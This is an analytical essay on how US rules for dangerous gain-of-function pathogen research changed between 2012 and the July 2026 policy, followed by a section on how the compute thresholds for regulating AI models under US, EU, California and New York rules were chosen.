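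A companion policy, announced in the Federal Register (2014), gave universities and other institutions their own duties from September 2015. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* noted that the 15 agents included bird flu and the Ebola virus, which was then spreading in West Africa. The agents did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases.

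In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, all unrelated to the bird-flu papers, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. One NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions naming projects it thought the pause covered. SARS and MERS viruses were not on the list of 15 that officials had drawn up two and a half years earlier. The pause covered more potential pandemic viruses than the earlier policy but fewer effects, since it did not mention drug resistance or the ability to evade detection.

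It also led to a long argument over what counts as enhancing a virus. In a project that NIH funded in 2014, scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of several coronaviruses, and the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Some critics say the pause should have applied. Others reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the scientists had not enhanced its ability to spread. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither the criteria for the pause nor those of the framework that replaced it. Whether a virus counts as enhanced depends on which trait one measures and which virus one compares it with. Scientists may also find out only by doing the experiment, but a funder has to decide beforehand.

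### From names to pandemic potential

In 2017 the White House and the health department replaced the pause with a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Without listing organisms, it defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. The pathogen was "enhanced" if somebody had made it more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. Only the health department set up a review process, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the definition had little effect on research funded by other departments.

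Covid-19 showed that a definition requiring high virulence could miss pathogens that kill many people by spreading widely. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the disease killed 1.1 per cent of Americans known to have caught it, far below the figure for H5N1. But 100 million cases at that rate would mean 1.1 million deaths, whereas a thousand cases at 60 per cent would mean 600. In 2022 the advisory board proposed extending review to research on pathogens with lower fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird-flu experiments, told the *New York Times* that the draft made important advances but left a lot unaddressed.

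The White House adopted much of this in May 2024, in a policy that merged the two systems. Category 1, dual-use research of concern, expanded from 15 agents to every select agent and some other pathogens. Category 2 was research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The policy lowered the severity requirement, so a pathogen could qualify if it was likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease. It counted "regardless of its progenitor agent", so research that began with a harmless microbe could still be covered. Enhancement could also mean making people's existing immunity less effective.

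Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that experiments to bring back extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny under the White House policy, which also put more emphasis on risks to plants and animals. Scientists had feared broader rules. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the final rules required more reviews than before but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

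Officials also avoided the term "gain of function" because it was vague, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The summary describes a commentary whose authors thought existing restrictions were insufficient and welcomed the policy's "concrete rules". The two categories look like a reasonable compromise, since Category 1 kept a list for the familiar dangers and Category 2 covered what a list would miss. But the policy never came into full effect, so nobody found out how well they worked together.

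### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or more transmissible, and that could have significant consequences for society. The order's list of covered activities resembled the earlier lists of effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

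The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some scientists welcomed stricter rules but thought the wording too broad, and that Lipsitch gave cautious support. NIH refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research from 7 May 2025, and in June it issued a notice on terminating or suspending such research. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) gave its scientists only the part of the definition about pathogenicity and transmissibility. Without the part about consequences, the definition covers a great deal of ordinary microbiology.

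NIH and other funders paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. But pausing these projects had some basis, since researchers who develop tuberculosis drugs often study how the bacteria become resistant, and drug resistance has been on every list of worrying effects since 2004. It is harder to defend the funders' decision to stop some antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

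The 120 days ran out in early September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. The temporary definition remained in use for more than ten months after the deadline.

### The policy of July 2026

The White House released the new policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July. The policy drops the list of agents, and UCLA (2026) told its researchers that it applies to all biological agents used in the life sciences. The United States Government (2026) describes the policy as a shift "from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". That is only partly accurate, because the 2017 framework and Category 2 of the 2024 policy had no list of organisms either, and the 2026 policy keeps a list of seven outcomes nearly identical to the effects in the 2012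 policy.

The U.S. policy classes research as dangerous gain-of-function if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of the seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The federal government will not fund such research. Earlier policies mostly triggered review, although the 2014 pause temporarily stopped funding. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

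The consequences test has to exclude a lot of harmless work. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microbe that can harm a human, animal, plant "or other living organism", or spoil food or materials. Read literally, the definition includes viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors use some of those viruses to treat infections, and altering which bacteria they attack is a change of host range. Such work falls outside the ban only because it has no serious consequence for society.

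The government's examples of serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects on agriculture, tourism and health care can together be significant. An "information hazard", meaning knowledge somebody could use to do harm, may also count. The policy gives no number of patients or dollars. A footnote adds that the potential benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the harm. Deciding whether the ban applies therefore involves weighing risks and benefits, much as reviewers did under the earlier policies.

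Another footnote places the creation of mirror organisms under the outcome of enhancing an agent's harmful consequences. These hypothetical microbes, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, could in theory threaten all living things. Without the footnote, scientists could have argued that the outcome did not cover mirror organisms because they would be new rather than enhanced versions of existing ones, so even a definition based on risk had to name them explicitly.

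The policy has a separate class for research that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have serious consequences. Agencies may fund this research after an independent body confirms that it is not the prohibited kind. The policy explains "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Research is banned if the risk is substantial, but the policy gives no probability for either threshold. Two competent virologists could therefore agree that an experiment had a 10 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether it was banned.

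**Computational work.** Scientists may build and use software to design new biological agents unless a foreign entity on a government list of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. This boundary is much clearer than the others, but it fits badly with the inclusion of information hazards, since a design is information and someone else could use private money to make the agent. In 2022, the advisory board had discussed the risk of programs that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor biology and artificial intelligence, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would provide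 a check at the point where a design becomes physical.

The ban covers only federal funding. In 2023 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that a quarter of American research on human pathogens was in the private sector. A government working group will consider how to extend controls to private research, but extending them would require further action, including legislation.

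The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. The government has changed its approach five times since 2012, about once every three years, mostly in response to events. A fixed schedule might make future changes more orderly, but it probably won't prompt them.

### One project under three definitions

Suppose a university team with federal funding studies an animal virus that occasionally infects people and makes them moderately ill. The virus is not on any government list and does not spread from person to person. The team proposes to alter it to find out whether it could.

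| Policy | Deciding question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Is the virus one of the 15 agents? | No, so the policy does not apply |
| 2024 | Could the altered virus spread widely and cause moderate to severe disease? | Probably, so the project falls into Category 2 and may go ahead only after federal review |
| 2026 | Is the team seeking one of the seven outcomes, and could the consequences be serious? | Yes, so the project cannot have federal funding |

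The experiment is equally dangerous in each row, but it has become harder to classify. In 2012 a clerk could have done it. By 2024, classifying it required a forecast about a virus that did not yet exist, and in 2026 it also requires a forecast about society.

Small changes to the plan also matter under the 2026 policy. If the team only wants to study how the virus behaves in cells, but experts see a non-trivial chance that the work will make it more transmissible, the project needs review. If the team uses only a computer to predict which changes would let the virus spread, the policy allows it. Some of these changes to the plan make the project safer, as the government intends. But a team could also describe its aim differently while planning much the same experiment, and the policy includes the words "substantial risk" to cover that case.

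### Are categories better than lists?

The history since 2012 supports moving away from lists of organisms. The list of 15 omitted SARS and MERS, and no list can name a virus that nobody has made. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a briefing for a federation of biology societies, describes the new approach as centred on the potential consequences of research. People worry about those consequences, and the name of a virus is only a proxy for them. A risk-based definition can also exclude harmless work on a notorious organism.

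But a definition can cover the right research and still be hard to follow. Even Lipsitch, who has asked for stricter controls for more than a decade, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the 2026 policy could prove either too lax or too strict, depending on how agencies carry it out. Vague wording could let dangerous projects through as well as stop safe ones. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on all infectious-disease research. The tuberculosis pauses make that effect plausible but don't show that it was intended.

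The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but objects that the definitions are broad, that the difference between dangerous and "potential" research is ambiguous, and that the penalties are high. These problems give a cautious scientist reason to avoid any research near the boundary. In an article that Nextgov quotes, Bhattacharya defends the policy on the grounds that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks. Most critics could accept both principles, since their complaint is that they cannot tell which experiments are prohibited.

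Some critics also dispute the ban itself, an objection that a clearer definition would not resolve. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a California hospital, argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding would undermine preparation for future outbreaks.

Because the 2026 policy is a ban, a harmless project that is misclassified can lose all federal funding. Under the 2012 and 2024 policies, the same mistake would only have led to a review. The class of "potential" research reduces this risk by sending doubtful cases to reviewers, but only if scientists can tell doubtful cases from prohibited ones.

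Another problem is how often institutions must apply the standard. Kaplow favours standards for situations that rarely arise. Truly dangerous experiments are rare, but institutions that receive federal life-science funds must now check all their life-science research against the definition. They therefore have to apply the standard afresh to a very large number of harmless projects, most of which they could have ruled out quickly with a list of agents.

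The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2025 that a broad definition may catch research that raises no safety concerns, a narrow one may have little effect, and people can manipulate either to keep their work outside a policy. Category 1 and Category 2 were one answer to this problem. The Fink committee proposed another, which was to keep the classes general and have experts add detailed guidelines as they gain experience. Worked examples would help most, particularly pairs of similar experiments on opposite sides of the line.

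The 2026 policy leaves that detail to guidance that the funding agencies must write and the White House must approve. One passage gives the agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline and says that projects already flagged by the agency will stay paused until NIH's own requirements are ready.

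## Who decides whether an experiment crosses the line?

A definition of dangerous research has no effect until somebody applies it to a particular experiment. Under US policy, the scientist who wants to do the experiment usually applies it first. The scientist's university decides next, and then the agency that funds the work.

The government extended this arrangement to universities in September 2014, in its companion policy on the 15 listed agents. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that scientists had to tell their employer if a project raised concerns, and that the employer had to evaluate the project and tell the government if it agreed, or risk losing federal money. Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office argued that scientists know their own research best, and that new concerns may arise after the government has finished its review. Under the 2024 policy, researchers still decided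 first whether their project fell into either category and then notified the funder, according to The Dispatch.

Hebbeler was right that a scientist knows more about an experiment than a funder who has only read the proposal, but the scientist also wants the grant. Later reviewers can correct a scientist who wrongly says that an experiment crosses the line, but often nobody rechecks one that the scientist has wrongly cleared. Suppose a project reaches federal reviewers only if the scientist, the university and the funder each recognise that it qualifies, and each recognises 80 per cent of the qualifying projects that reach them. Only about half of the qualifying projects will reach federal reviewers, even if everyone is honest.

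### How many projects reached federal review

The 2017 framework gave funders a larger role. An agency within the health department had to refer a proposal to a departmental group if the proposed research was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the results in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The framework was then five years old, and GAO obtained the files on two awards that had gone through this review, both for making such pathogens more transmissible.

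Outsiders can't be sure of the full count. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department's website on approved projects is no longer active. The department also never published how many of the proposals referred by funders were later withdrawn.

This was partly because the definition was narrow. The government's biosecurity advisory board warned in January 2023 that requiring a pathogen to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could cause reviewers to overlook some research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. GAO also found that funders had no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", so one official might refer a proposal that another would not.

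When the government checked a few hundred projects on the 15 listed pathogens in 2014, it found that only a handful met the criteria for special attention. Supporters of the existing rules cited the small number as evidence that oversight was adequate. Very few scientists may have wanted to do such experiments, but the number would also be small if funders were failing to recognise projects they should have referred. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by re-examining a large sample of the proposals that funders had not referred. GAO examined one grant that fell outside the framework because the scientists were studying pathogens without enhancing them.

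The advisory board made 13 recommendations, including clearer definitions and a wider range of pathogens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. GAO asked the health department to write a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and to explain who sat on its review group. So little was known about the group's members that GAO could not tell whether they had the expertise to judge the risks, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the requests. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department had met neither request by December 2025, although federal departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on pathogen research over the past decade.

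### The Wuhan grant

In 2014 NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to study how bat coronaviruses might start to infect people. Its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology made the combined viruses that caused the dispute over enhancement. Both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework might have applied to these viruses, and both depended on what scientists expected an experiment to do.

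The pause also covered research that made a virus more able to cause disease, so the defenders' point that the original virus could already infect human cells addresses only half of its wording. Mice infected with one of the altered viruses became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said the work had escaped review because this result was unexpected, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. NIH also asked for the laboratory notes but did not get them.

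If the scientists really did not expect the result, NIH had a reasonable case that neither rule applied. The rules themselves were weak because they allowed surprise as an excuse, and it is hard to check what a scientist expected without records from the time. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years over how it had supervised and reported the work.

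The meaning of these rules is a separate question from the origin of Covid-19. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely cause, while the minority found that both a natural origin and an accident remained plausible.

### The Boston University study

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University reported that they had combined parts of two variants of the Covid-19 virus and tested the result in mice. Headlines announced a deadly new strain. NIH rebuked the university for not seeking the government's permission, but Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the altered virus was less lethal than the original strain. The university replied that it did not need permission because its own safety committee had approved the study and it had paid for the experiments itself.

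Again, whether the scientists had enhanced a pathogen depended on which strain the new virus was compared with. It combined parts of the original strain and Omicron, a milder variant. In mice, it was less lethal than the original strain but more lethal than Omicron. The university compared it with the original strain, while its critics compared it with Omicron. The framework did not specify which comparison was correct.

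It was also unclear whether the Covid-19 virus was virulent enough for the framework to cover it. GAO gave it as an example of a pandemic pathogen, but the advisory board wanted to widen the definition to clearly include such viruses, which suggests that the existing wording might not cover them.

Listing the Covid-19 virus as a select agent could have settled the matter, but health officials had kept it off the list to avoid hampering the pandemic response. They could not simply list it and waive the requirements, because the law lets the department do so for no more than 60 days in a public health emergency.

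### Bad faith and honest disagreement

Both disputes were largely about how to interpret a rule, since the two sides mostly agreed on which viruses the scientists had made. The missing notes leave more room for suspicion in the Wuhan case, but a scientist can refuse to share notes, or be unable to get them from a partner abroad, without having lied in a proposal.

A scientist who expects an experiment to make a virus more dangerous but tells the funder otherwise is acting in bad faith, and emails, notes and earlier drafts can provide evidence of this. Another scientist might expect a small chance of the same result, say so openly, and conclude that the chance is too small for the result to be "reasonably anticipated". That conclusion may be wrong, but the scientist's emails will only show that it was sincere.

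Penalties can deter a scientist who knowingly hides a risk, but one who is honestly unsure whether an experiment crosses the line needs a clearer standard, such as a probability or a set of worked examples. Many cases probably fall between the two, because people whose careers depend on a grant can sincerely persuade themselves that a risk is too small to mention. The best protection against that is to have someone with no stake in the grant decide.

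### What the 2026 policy changes

Under the July 2026 policy, scientists still make the first decision. Before applying for federal money, they must attest in writing whether their project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so. A designated university official then certifies that the application is truthful, and the government monitors compliance "under penalty of law".

If a scientist thinks a project may be covered by the policy, a review body at the university has to help analyse its risks and benefits. The body must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages universities to include people from the local community but does not require it.

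Doubtful projects then go to a single federal review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. These requirements partly address GAO's complaint about secrecy. The body is less independent than its title, "independent third-party review body", suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials.

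The federal body may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. This addresses the main weakness of the earlier system, in which a wrong "no" might never come to light. But "may" and "up to" mean that the body could audit none and still comply. If scientists filed 10,000 negative attestations a year, auditing a quarter of them would mean 2,500 audits, about ten every working day, by a body that also has to review the doubtful projects. Auditors who read only the proposal could catch a scientist who had misread the rule, but they would need to see what was happening in the laboratory to catch one who had lied.

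Scientists who break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and their universities may face the same penalties. Agencies must also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who knowingly obtain public money by deception. In a legal analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, Baer (2026) advises universities to document the scientific basis for each classification rather than treat it as a routine checkbox.

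Under the policy, scientists are also responsible for dangers they did not expect. If research turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the university and the funder within 24 hours. Failing to "recognize and report" an unexpected danger carries the same five-year maximum penalty as deliberately filing a false attestation. Agencies could still treat honest mistakes more leniently, but the United States Government does not tell them to.

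### Have agencies met the deadlines?

The deadlines run from 20 July 2026.

| Deadline | What has to happen | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | Agencies set up the federal review body | No public announcement apparent |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance, and officials list the foreign entities of concern | No public guidance or lists apparent |
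| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Universities set up review bodies, appoint a responsible official and begin annual training; agencies add the rules to awards | Not yet due |

Agencies may have met the first two deadlines without announcing it. They could have set up the review body without publicity, and officials only have to publish the lists "as appropriate". An agency could also point to the policy's other deadline for guidance, which is 180 days. But universities can't use guidance they haven't seen. In late November the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, a compliance page for its researchers, gave a contact address for the university's review body but mentioned no guidance from any agency.

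The page also shows why universities need guidance. Its definition of potentially dangerous research and its description of what is banned both omit the requirement that the research could have serious consequences for society. A scientist relying on the page would conclude that the government had stopped funding every experiment that alters which hosts a microbe infects, however harmless. The page also refers to a sponsor's "own" third-party review body, but the policy creates one for the whole government.

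Delay hurts scientists whose projects NIH has already paused, because even a project that reviewers would quickly clear has to wait for the guidance and the review body.

### Research without federal money

The 2026 policy requires any university that receives federal life-science funds to also check its privately funded research, and to tell its main federal funder each year about any that is dangerous or potentially dangerous. Boston University could therefore no longer decline to tell the government about the experiment on the grounds that it had paid for it with its own money. But it could still go ahead, because the ban applies only to federal funding.

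A company or institute with no federal funding does not have to report anything. The government strongly encourages it to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may affect its eligibility for federal money later. That warning gives little incentive to a company that never intends to apply. In 2009, GAO first called for a single federal body to assess the combined risks of the country's high-containment laboratories, including private ones. The government had not created one by December 2025.

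Stricter rules for federally funded scientists could make this gap matter more. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2025 that cutting off federal money might encourage researchers to move to private companies or to countries with fewer restrictions. A scientist who moved for that reason would run the same experiment with less oversight.

### How penalties affect borderline work

A scientist with a borderline project now has three options. Declaring it harmless risks up to five years without funding if an auditor disagrees. Declaring it potentially dangerous means months of review, after which the federal body may decide that the government cannot fund it. The scientist can avoid both risks by choosing a different project. The government wants this if the abandoned experiment is dangerous, but if it is harmless, any findings it would have produced are lost.

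Universities have similar incentives. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2023), a group of researchers in the field, responded to proposals to give institutions more responsibility by warning that some might shut down areas of research they lacked the capacity to review. Others might set the threshold for review too high and miss the chance to add safeguards. EBRC also saw benefits, since a university can often review a project faster than the government, and scientists who have to classify their own work may think harder about safety. Those benefits depend on universities having enough qualified reviewers, which is easier for a large medical school than for a small college.

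Scientists may also report too much. In June 2025, NIH told grant holders to report any work that met its temporary definition, including unfunded collaborations. They had 13 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. With so little time and such a broad definition, the cautious choice was to report any work they were unsure about.

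Over-reporting is safer than concealment, but it takes up reviewers' time. Suppose 5 of 300 projects need federal review. If scientists refer those 5 and another 55 that don't, more than nine-tenths of the reviewers' cases are unnecessary. Reviewers could reduce that share by publishing short explanations of why they cleared projects, with sensitive details removed, so that scientists with similar projects would know how to classify them. The policy requires an annual report on the body's recommendations but does not specify whether the report will explain the reasoning behind them.

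## How were the compute thresholds for AI chosen?

Under the 2026 pathogen policy, scientists have to predict what an experiment might do to society before they know whether the government will fund it. An AI company, by contrast, can find out whether a compute threshold applies to its model by counting the arithmetic operations used to train it. This total is called training compute. Most of the operations are additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

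### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which gives a simple estimate:

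training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was about this size.

The other method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Chips in a real training run might reach 40 per cent of that speed, so 20,000 of them would take about 24 weeks to train the model above. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act include an annex on both methods.

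The six-operation formula covers pretraining, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Companies then train the model further, for example to follow instructions. The AI Act counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, including any used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because later training usually added about 1 per cent and regulators would otherwise have to recount after every small change. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, it added 14 per cent. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pretraining and 14 per cent more afterwards would total about 1.03 × 10^25, crossing the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 only if the later training counted. Companies have since used much more computing for later training, which weakens the case for leaving it out.

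### What each rule requires

All the compute thresholds below are triggers. None forbids a company to train a larger model.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
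| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, 2025 | 10^23, if the model can generate language, images or video | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Not legally binding |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, undergo audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
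| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, with extra duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26, with the main duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

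President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by danger. According to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a model qualified if it performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A company could hardly check that before training, so the order set a temporary bright-line threshold of 10^26 operations and told the Commerce Department to write technical criteria to replace it.

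The order also required companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed, 10^20 operations per second. The threshold for models was a total of 10^26 operations, but *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, mistakenly gave it as 10^26 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

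The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days, also used 10^26, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes. The Trump administration dropped that rule as well.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria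 such as test results and the number of users. The threshold therefore determines whether the company or the Commission has to make the case for an exception.

The lower figure of 10^23 helps to identify which models are "general-purpose". The Act's preamble says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. Under the formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission's first draft proposed 10^22. The same model would reach that figure after 1.7 trillion tokens. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) takes the change as a sign that the Commission expects the criteria to evolve.

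Many companies adapt models trained by others. Under the guidelines, such a company generally becomes responsible for a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The European Commission says its approach spares the vast majority of developers who build on existing models. However, the rule is based on the amount of compute used, and a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards.

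California's SB 1047 treated a modified model as new after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The newer law requires much less of companies. The largest must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and every developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

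New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version largely follows California's law, and it replaced a test based on what companies spent on training with one based on their revenue.

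### Evidence of danger, or the size of GPT-4?

In 2023 the most capable public model was OpenAI's GPT-4. The research organisation Epoch estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is half that figure, and the American threshold of 10^26 is five times it.

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested in a paper on regulating frontier AI that one simple approach would be to treat any model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a history of the European negotiations, traces the idea of an exact threshold to this paper. The executive order used the same number three months later, though its drafters may not have taken it from the paper.

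Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing on the order, told TIME that an official had said the threshold was set to miss current models and probably catch the next generation. Scharre called computing power a "crude proxy" for capabilities. RAND, a research institute, helped draft the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of the order, complained of RAND's "outsized role" in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), although a RAND spokesperson, cited in the same letter, described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

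During the negotiations, European officials discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. On 28 November 2023 a compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the presumption at 10^26, with a separate test for models that had at least 10,000 business users. By 7 December negotiators had lowered the figure to 10^25, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The bigger dispute was over whether to have binding rules at all. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*.

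The lower threshold, 10^25, fitted the rest of the text better. Both versions defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. At 10^26, the law would not have presumed that any existing model, even the most advanced, had such capabilities. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Q&A issued days after the deal, explained that 10^25 captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that the capabilities of models above the threshold were "not yet well enough understood".

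Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, thought people knew enough about the same generation of models for the law to leave them out. He defended the 10^26 threshold on the grounds that developers had tested existing models for highly hazardous capabilities. European officials, by contrast, put their threshold below GPT-4 because they did not know how dangerous it was.

Neither argument shows at what amount of compute models become dangerous. Some abilities do seem to appear suddenly as training compute grows. In the law-journal article's example, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but performance improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. But other abilities appeared at other amounts, and some researchers think the jumps are partly due to how people score the tests. None of the officials cited a comparable jump in a dangerous ability at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

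The numbers therefore came mostly from the size of the largest models of the day. This is a reasonable basis for a trigger, because the models nobody has yet examined are usually the largest, and a line near the largest existing model triggers review of the least understood ones. But the line stops singling out new models once many companies have trained models of that size. Like the 14-day limit in 1990, the American line restricted nothing that anyone was yet doing. The European line did cover existing models, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for those they put on the EU market before August 2025.

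The biological threshold was less well justified than the general one. It was a thousand times lower, on the reasonable assumption that specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Little research had established how the abilities of biological models grow with compute, and the quality of the data seemed to matter more. Such models also needed about a hundred times less compute than general ones, so many more laboratories could train them. In one well-known demonstration, scientists used a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A threshold low enough to include programs like that might cover much of computational biology.

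### The case for compute

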